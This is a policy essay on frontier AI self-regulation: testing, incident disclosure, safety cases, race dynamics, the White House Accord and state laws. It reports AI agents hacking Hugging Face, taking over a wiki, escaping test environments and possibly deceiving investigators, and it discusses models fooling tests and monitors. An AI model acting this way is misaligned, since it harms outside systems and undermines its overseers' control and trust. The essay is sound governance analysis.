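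Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its August risk report argues that, for several kinds of misaligned behaviour, a catastrophe is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. One reason may be that an AI agent working for its developer can be close to the code and computers used to build the next model. For biological weapons, customers' use is probably the greater risk, because a wide release gives many more criminals a chance to misuse the model. Keeping a model in-house can therefore reduce the risk from biological weapons but leave the risk from misaligned behaviour almost unchanged.

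### Outside testing by invitation

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and it is one of the most experienced government testers. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government says AISI tests models before and after release and works with the country's cybersecurity and defence experts.

But developers don't have to take part, and AISI can't always run every test. After the incident in its own cyber test, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It could resume most of its testing only around the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies kept releasing models in the meantime. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released.

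Outside partners helped test Mythos 5.1, and one saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published it. This is a good argument for outside testing, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and chose who ran the rest.

Developers can also control what testers publish. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions and had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information. Still, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing conclusions based on private data. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

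Investigators had better access after the Hugging Face breach. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra, one of the investigators, did not think that agent had deceived them but could not be sure. The investigators also focused on one week in July, although the first signs of trouble appeared in May.

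A thorough investigation would need much more, The Decoder reported. Investigators can't find out why a model misbehaved if they see only what it did. METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove some of that data and see whether the behaviour changes. This would be expensive, and companies would have to trust outsiders with some of their most valuable secrets.

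### What has improved

Developers have started to explain more of the reasoning behind their decisions. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a list of test scores, it sets out what has to be true for the conclusion to hold, so critics can challenge the weakest step.

Anthropic's August risk report has much of this structure. Its section on misaligned models makes eight main claims, several of them divided into smaller ones. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model, of a kind the company has not detected, is very unlikely. Another is that if such a problem did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A simple calculation combines the two:

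Risk = chance of a hidden problem × chance that controls fail if there is one

A safety case can badly underestimate risk if it treats two safeguards as independent when the same ability could defeat both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a hidden problem is 2% and the chance that controls fail is 40%. The risk of both happening is 0.8%. But if the model recognises many of the tests, the chance of a hidden problem might really be 6%. A model that can fool a test can probably also fool a monitor, so the chance that controls fail might rise to 70%. The risk would then be 4.2%, more than five times the original estimate.

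A company can also use a safety case before release. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release. If OpenAI applies these requirements strictly, they will close part of the gap that the July breach exposed, although the company will still be reviewing its own safety cases.

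Companies are also watching their models more closely before release. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its most capable models whenever those models use tools in training or evaluations. If a monitor raises a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents left it less certain.

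Government testing has become stronger too. Before AISI resumed its riskiest work, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It has also agreed to work with Germany and with Australia's AI safety institute, and has published some of its testing software for others to use. This should save new institutes time, though they will still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

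Independent groups are trying to make reviews more consistent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes methods for examining a company's internal incidents and for judging whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught. Irregular is developing standards for safe testing after its own mistake. If these methods work, standards bodies could adopt them instead of starting from nothing, as the experts drafting Europe's AI standards often had to.

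Companies now disclose far more about incidents than they did at the start of 2026, but outsiders have had to correct the record several times. In September, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that incidents went further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

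OpenAI also stayed silent about agents that had taken over a German coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. It said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has since called for standards on when and how companies should disclose such incidents. A useful standard would set a deadline and require the company to tell the people affected, even if the incident resembled an earlier one.

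## What happens when ethics is left to developers

A company that writes, applies and checks its own rules can act in good faith and still reach conclusions that suit its business.

### How a company applies its own principles

Companies rarely disagree about ethical principles in the abstract. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies. The documents were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but they differed substantially on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

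Two companies could both promise transparency, for example, and one might publish its model's weights while the other publishes a long system card and keeps the weights secret. Both could claim to have kept their promise. A company that can choose how to interpret its promise has a reason to prefer the cheaper interpretation, and outsiders will struggle to prove that it chose wrongly.

The company also controls most of the evidence. Anthropic decided how to interpret a saturated manipulation test of its own model, and OpenAI decided that its agents' takeover of a German wiki was too similar to earlier incidents to need disclosing.

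A developer that breaks its own ethical principles usually faces few consequences. Customers can sue a developer that breaks a contract, but a promise to be "responsible" is normally too vague to enforce. The remaining risk is to the company's reputation, which suffers only if people find out and remember.

### Why medicine's principles work better

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading because medicine backs its principles with institutions that AI development lacks.

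Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of improving the patient's health, and doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders, and the people its systems affect may not be its customers. For example, a rejected job applicant has no relationship with the vendor whose software scored the application.

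Anthropic is a partial exception because it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. But that status gives members of the public no right to sue if they think the directors struck the wrong balance.

Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it has revised its standards after scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for instance, followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with different habits, and their professional codes are short and abstract. A surgeon usually sees how an operation turned out, whereas a developer may never learn how a design choice affected people.

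Hospitals have ethics committees and past cases to help them apply a principle to a particular patient, but developers have few proven equivalents. Mittelstadt found that methods for building values into technology had mostly been tried in universities, where researchers were not under pressure to release a product.

Medicine and computing differ most in their penalties. A medical board can take away the licence a doctor needs to work. The IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), two of the largest computing associations, can expel a member, but most programmers don't need a licence, so an expelled member can usually keep working.

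Mittelstadt cites some evidence that penalties matter. One study found that the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on professional behaviour found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

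This argument is partly out of date, because frontier safety frameworks are more specific than the principles of 2019 and the EU AI Act has created legal duties. But the point about enforcement still applies to any framework that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. Licensing could give some professional backing to an engineer who refused to cut corners, but it would help less at a frontier company where the chief executive makes the final decision on a release. Mittelstadt also recommended treating AI ethics as a problem of organisations instead of individuals, which fits these companies better.

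In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Developers Need a Code of Responsible Conduct* (2022), the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich said that even a highly ethical company can't keep AI development ethical by itself, because corporate standards "don't change whether bad practices happen elsewhere." He compared AI with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which biologists agreed not to use on human eggs, sperm or embryos. When one researcher edited embryos anyway, journals and conferences shut him out, and China later imprisoned him. Reich doubted that anyone could name an AI scientist who had lost their place in the field because of a model they built.

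The CRISPR case makes professional norms look slightly more effective than they were, since they did not stop the experiment and a government imposed the harshest punishment. But the norms covered every laboratory, which a single company's ethics code can't do.

### A game with two companies

A game shows why competition can override good intentions. Suppose two companies, A and B, are preparing new AI models. Each can be careful and finish its safety work, or it can rush. The payoffs are invented, and the first number in each cell is company A's.

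| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for rushing. Rushing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

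Even if the leaders of both companies want everyone to be careful, the result is the same, because neither company can choose for the other.

If A is careful out of principle, it gets 0 and B gets 4. The public then faces one rushed model instead of two, so Reich goes slightly too far in saying that society is no better off. The benefit could still be small if A's customers move to B.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. Suppose the public loses 2 from each rushed model. When both companies rush, they gain a total of 2 and the public loses 4. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made a similar complaint about frontier developers, quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He said the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions, and called for legal liability, regulation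 and a change in "race dynamics."

Suppose a careful company also gains r from a better reputation. If its rival is careful, the company gets 3 + r by being careful and 4 by rushing. If its rival rushes, it gets r by being careful and 1 by rushing. When r is greater than 1, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies end up careful without any law.

### What a race to the top needs

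Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on a similar idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top," in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure pushes its rivals to copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

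In the game, r comes from the approval of recruits, customers and journalists. The strategy works only if their approval is worth more than the advantage of rushing, and if they can tell which company is careful.

The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a reputation for care is worth g. A company that rushes can claim to be careful and enjoy the same reputation unless somebody exposes it. If the chance of exposure is v, the careful company's advantage is:

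r = v × g

With a g of 3, a company benefits from taking care only if v is greater than one third. If outsiders would catch a false claim only one time in five, r is 0.6 and both companies rush, even though their customers value safety highly. Mittelstadt made the same point, that a developer gives up nothing by signing a vague code and can improve its reputation immediately.

Amodei's evidence comes from his own experience of hiring, and he gives no figures. It also doesn't show how much a rival will sacrifice. A company might willingly copy a practice that sets it back very little, such as publishing a research method, but refuse to delay its best model by three months. The rapid spread of frontier safety frameworks shows that companies copy each other's documents, which is encouraging but requires a much smaller sacrifice than copying a delay.

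The necessary r also rises with the prize. If the payoff from rushing alone were 8 instead of 4, a company facing a careful rival would need an r above 5 to stay careful. The real prizes are very large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites reports that a planned stock market listing could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions." The delay could relieve some pressure from shareholders, though OpenAI was reportedly still trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

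Recruitment can fail as a source of r if employees think all the leading companies are bad. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Several Anthropic employees publicly supported him. A resignation like this can embarrass a company, but it doesn't reward competitors for being more careful.

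Real companies also face each other repeatedly, which can make it easier for them to stay careful. Suppose each stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in each round afterwards. Staying careful has the higher expected total payoff if the chance of another round is always above one third.

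Companies can restrain each other informally only if each can see what the other is doing and expects the competition to continue. A company that believes its next model could give it a permanent lead has little to fear from later competition. If AI systems start to build much better successors, more companies may come to believe this, and informal restraint could weaken just as the models become more dangerous.

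Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, but that a leading company speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can check some of those choices, but to judge the strategy as a whole they would need to know how fast AI would have advanced if Anthropic had never existed, which they can't observe.

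### Promises under pressure

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. This decision is easy to understand in terms of the game, where a company that promises to stay careful whatever its rivals do may end up with 0 while they get 4. A promise to pause only if others do avoids that outcome and might encourage them to agree. But if every company waits for the others, nobody pauses. A promise that a company can withdraw under pressure also gives the public little protection.

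In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, with a great deal of money depending on it.

Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies in a resignation post of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," Nolan reports. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly supported the post and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

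Coxon criticised Anthropic and OpenAI alike, so the post is not evidence that Anthropic is less safe. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss, since Amodei himself says being ahead accelerates the field. He argues that Anthropic reduces the total risk by changing how everyone else behaves. A critic can accept that Anthropic has better safeguards than some rivals and still reject this argument, because a slightly safer company could make the race as a whole more dangerous.

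Public criticism can punish a company for breaking its promises, which a race to the top requires. But if the company that talks most about risk also attracts the most criticism, its rivals may conclude that they should say less.

Developers may also disregard warnings from inside their own companies. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and that the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

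OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face breach puts more weight on poor communication between the team that noticed trouble in May and the leaders who handled a related problem in July. The newspaper and the company may be describing different warnings, so both accounts could be true. Better reporting lines would help if leaders never heard a warning, but if they heard it and preferred speed, somebody would need the power to overrule them.

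### The White House Accord

On the day the New York Times report appeared, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI) with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, now part of SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

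Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg had started thinking about it at a state dinner only the week before. The pledge fits on one page, plus a page of signatures.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a frontier developer should have:

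1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
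4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord has an advantage over the bills that would let the government block a release. Because it covers training, it applies to models a company never intends to sell, including the kind that broke into Hugging Face. The second layer also addresses one of OpenAI's main failures, not using safeguards it already had.

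*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the signatories already followed several of the accord's practices and that their controls did not always work. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

The Accord also leaves the difficult decisions to the companies. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) noted that it names no auditors. The external auditor must assess whether the controls work, but the company designs them and decides what they are for. A company with modest aims could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious aims. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, so customers and governments may never see them.

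The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
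| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance |

The auditor's contract could begin a month before the standards exist. That might be useful if the auditor helps the company see what it is missing, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging it later. The audit has no completion deadline. The last item, a meeting, is a weaker commitment still, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

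A company that breaks the Accord faces no set penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Other laws still apply. Campaigners have filed a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, and a company that lied to customers about an audit might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would catch people who misused AI.

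In the two-company game, a penalty for rushing works like a reputation for care. A fine with an expected cost above 1 would make care the best choice for both companies. The Accord sets no fine, so it has to work by raising v, the chance that somebody exposes a company that rushes. An auditor who reports privately to the board may help directors restrain a reckless chief executive, but does much less to inform the customers and recruits who are supposed to reward care.

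Supporters disagree about what the Accord is for. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start." Zuckerberg also called it a start and said companies wanted to give customers confidence that the technology worked as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The Accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into regulation.

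Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that companies' ethical declarations give politicians a reason not to regulate. The Accord could have this effect, since Trump opposes new federal rules and can now point to it as an alternative. But it didn't cause the deadlock in Congress, which had failed to agree on a bill before the Accord. The first audits could also show lawmakers which requirements are practical, but only if the companies share the results with them.

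### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them as the first part of a wider plan to slow frontier AI. Nolan reports that they will stay permanently, have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and be able to publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

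These terms address several weaknesses of ordinary outside testing.

| | METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The Accord's external auditor | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten business days | No date for finishing | Permanent |
| Task | Study whether the model could greatly speed up AI research | Assess whether the company's controls work | Verify safety practices and report incidents |
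| Findings | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary | The board committee receives reports | Evaluators can publish without Anthropic's editorial control |

An evaluator already inside an AI company can watch a model during training and talk to the people who built it. If staff warn that a test is unsafe, the evaluator may hear about it at the time instead of reading their emails after an accident. This could have been valuable at OpenAI in May.

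Hosting evaluators can also help customers identify a careful company. A careful company has less to fear from independent publication than one that only claims to be careful, so agreeing to it is more convincing than signing a statement of principles. In the game, suppose g is 3 and evaluators raise the chance of exposing a false claim from 20% to 50%. The reputation advantage then rises from 0.6 to 1.5, enough to make care the best choice. This requires customers to treat a refusal to host evaluators as a warning sign.

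The right to publish lets evaluators warn the public that a release is dangerous, but the terms Nolan describes don't let them stop it. Evaluators will also need to withhold trade secrets and instructions that could help someone build a weapon, so a company will have some legitimate reasons to object to publication. If the evaluators and the company disagree about what to withhold, someone independent should decide.

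Evaluators may also become less independent over time. They will share offices with the people they assess, and some may hope to work for the company later. A company that pays them directly can also threaten not to renew their contract. That threat would be weaker if a fund financed by all frontier developers chose and paid the evaluators, or if evaluators had long contracts that the company couldn't cancel after a critical report.

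Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the Accord encouraged similar steps elsewhere. The Accord's auditor is a much weaker check than embedded evaluators, but it came 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, so rivals did accept some outside scrutiny quickly. Anthropic's example was not the only reason, since the summer's incidents had already put every developer under pressure. If other companies grant permanent access and uncensored publication without a president asking them to sign an agreement, that will be stronger evidence of a race to the top.

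A company can change the terms of a voluntary commitment to host evaluators, just as it can with a voluntary commitment to pause. It is most likely to want to do so when the evaluators are about to publish something damaging.

### The case for self-regulation

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They can read internal logs, examine earlier versions and repeat a test within hours. Trump used this argument to defend the Accord, saying it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex. That is partly true, but outsiders also know less partly because companies restrict their access. Embedded evaluators would let outsiders learn much of what the developers know.

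Self-regulation is also fast. The companies aim to have minimum internal standards about four months after signing the Accord, whereas EN 18286 took almost 41 months to gain legal effect. The two aren't equivalent, since the European experts had to reach agreement across many countries and each AI company can write its own document. But a rough control in January may prevent more harm than a better one three years later, provided the company replaces it when a better one is available.

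A company's own principles can also be useful before official standards exist. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges that critics find such principles vague, but proposes that internal auditors check a system against them before deployment. The auditors would treat each failure to meet a principle as a risk to investigate. A company that promised fairness, for instance, would have to say which groups its tool might harm and test for that harm. Such an audit can find problems while engineers can still fix them, and it leaves a written record that an outside auditor could later examine.

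Good private rules can then spread and become public rules. The signatories of the Accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Deutscher reports that the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with contributions from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives. Official committees could save time by starting from methods that companies have tried, but they would have to check that the methods protect the public and don't just suit the companies that wrote them.

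Londono (2026) gives a version of this defence in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. The paper describes the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, while leaving other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

These advantages are greatest when a company's own customers suffer from its mistakes and can see them. If a coding assistant keeps deleting files, programmers will complain and switch to a competitor, so its developer has a strong reason to fix the problem even if no law requires it. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not have avoided harm by choosing a more careful supplier, because OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test it did not know about.

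## Ways to write and revise rules faster

Public rules can protect bystanders such as Hugging Face only if they arrive in time. Governments and standards bodies have tried several ways to produce them faster. Most save time at one or two stages but give up some scrutiny, precision or binding force.

### Keeping the details out of the law

A legislature can put a lasting duty into law and leave the technical details to a document that experts can change without another vote. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice explains how.

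Work on the code began in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, took comments from more than 1,000 participants and finished in July 2025. The work took just over nine months, compared with almost 41 for EN 18286, partly because the experts didn't need national standards bodies to vote on the text. They still missed the Act's deadline by ten weeks, so companies had about three weeks to study the final text before their duties began.

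Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act by other means.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so signing the code is a way to demonstrate compliance but doesn't guarantee it. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how willingly it will use them.

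The code leaves the hardest decision, how much systemic risk is acceptable, to each company. That probably helped the experts finish it quickly, since they didn't have to agree on a limit.

Broad duties in general have a similar problem. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) points out that a regulator can set a numerical limit on a factory's emissions, but AI risks can rarely be reduced to a single number. A small company without its own specialists may not know what a broad duty requires, and may avoid using AI for fear of breaking the law.

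A government can save even more time by relying on laws it already has. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) reports that Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 but dropped them in December 2025. The country's Productivity Commission had argued that AI-specific rules should be a last resort and that regulators should compare AI's risks with the risks of what people use now, not with zero risk. Existing discrimination law can apply to a hiring tool on the day it goes on sale. Existing laws are less useful for dangers that lawmakers did not anticipate, such as an agent escaping from a test.

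Legislatures can also move quickly under pressure. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later. It postponed duties and added a ban on "nudification" apps, the ninth practice on the Commission's list of prohibited uses. But few people defend these apps, so lawmakers could agree to ban them much more easily than they could agree on how accurate a medical system should be.

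### Giving committees a first draft

The US standards agency, NIST, is trying to shorten drafting with "zero drafts." Its staff collect comments from anyone who wants to contribute, write a preliminary text and offer it to a private standards body, which can then revise it and take it through the usual process. NIST began the pilot in 2025 and has published outlines for documenting datasets and models and for testing AI systems.

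A charity can comment on a zero draft without paying someone to sit on a committee for years. A zero draft probably saves only a modest amount of time, though. Drafting took about 12 of the 41 months spent on EN 18286, so a zero draft that halved that stage would have cut the total to 35 months. NIST can't make a committee accept its text, and members may reopen every argument that NIST staff thought they had settled.

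In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering their security, their identity and how they work together. One project looks at what stops hospitals, banks and schools from adopting agents, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*. NIST began this work before standards for older predictive systems, such as hiring tools, were finished. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" measuring these older systems, which most organisations still use.

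NIST is also studying the tests themselves. In one project, researchers pit programs that generate deepfakes against programs that detect them, which shows how well each works and improves the measurements. This research is slower than drafting a standard, but a committee can't include a useful test in a standard until someone has developed it.

### Holding companies to their own plans

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a frontier safety framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. Lawmakers did not have to wait for a technical standard, because each company's framework supplies the details.

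New York's RAISE Act took longer. Legislators passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after the act first passed.

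Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws' penalties and reporting deadlines.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
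| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeated violation | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a company can write one set of documents for both. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, which should let the state fill gaps without new legislation (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The law firm Davis Polk adds that the office can accept federal reporting rules in place of its own, so companies would not have to report the same incident twice.

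These laws make a company's promise enforceable only until the company changes it. They can require the company to publish the change, but not to keep the old promise. SB 53, for example, was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Such laws may also encourage companies to make vague promises, which are hard to break.

Under the state laws, developers may also not have to report near misses, even though these can give regulators the earliest warning. The reporting rules mostly cover incidents that cause actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, apart from cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

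### Attempts to override the states

State laws have advanced while Congress has argued about replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)), though an executive order can't itself repeal a state law.

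Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed, but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Many laws don't clearly separate the two. For instance, a rule on chatbots for children might require a company to train its model differently.

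Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but harmful overall because it overrode too many state laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override and introduced the FRONTIER Act. Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," according to Capitol Releases, though he still wanted changes.

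The FRONTIER Act would still replace the central parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says states could not impose their own duties on developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

The sponsors argue that companies need one national standard instead of a patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). For frontier models, the state rules are already fairly similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all three states. A federal law would cover the other 47 states, but it would also stop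 states from trying new rules, such as the yearly audits Illinois required.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was still in a House committee in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January. The state laws therefore still stood in early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

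### Sandboxes and scheduled reviews

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator temporarily relaxes some rules so that companies can test a product on real users under supervision. Officials see how the product behaves before they write permanent rules, so they get the evidence they need sooner. Britain proposed AI sandboxes in October 2025, and the EU AI Act requires member states to set them up.

The best-known model is the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016 for financial technology. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies in the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than similar companies outside it. This shows that the sandbox helped companies attract investors, but it doesn't show whether the sandbox improved rules or protected customers.

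A regulatory sandbox suits an AI medical assistant or hiring tool, because a few hundred supervised cases can reveal common errors. Like a staged release, it reveals little about rare catastrophes. It also exposes the people in the trial to risk while officials learn how the system behaves.

Scheduled reviews are a way to update rules that have become outdated, which can happen quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, included a compute threshold. Four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched leading Western models with much less training compute. Mueller and Yoo report that critics said the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act nevertheless use the same figure, 10²⁶.

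SB 53 requires officials to regularly review its definitions and recommend whether to update them, but legislators still have to act on the recommendations. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold directly, which is faster, but not lower it. Raising the threshold would help if cheap chips brought too many ordinary models under the law, but not if a dangerous model were trained below the threshold, which is the problem R1 raised.

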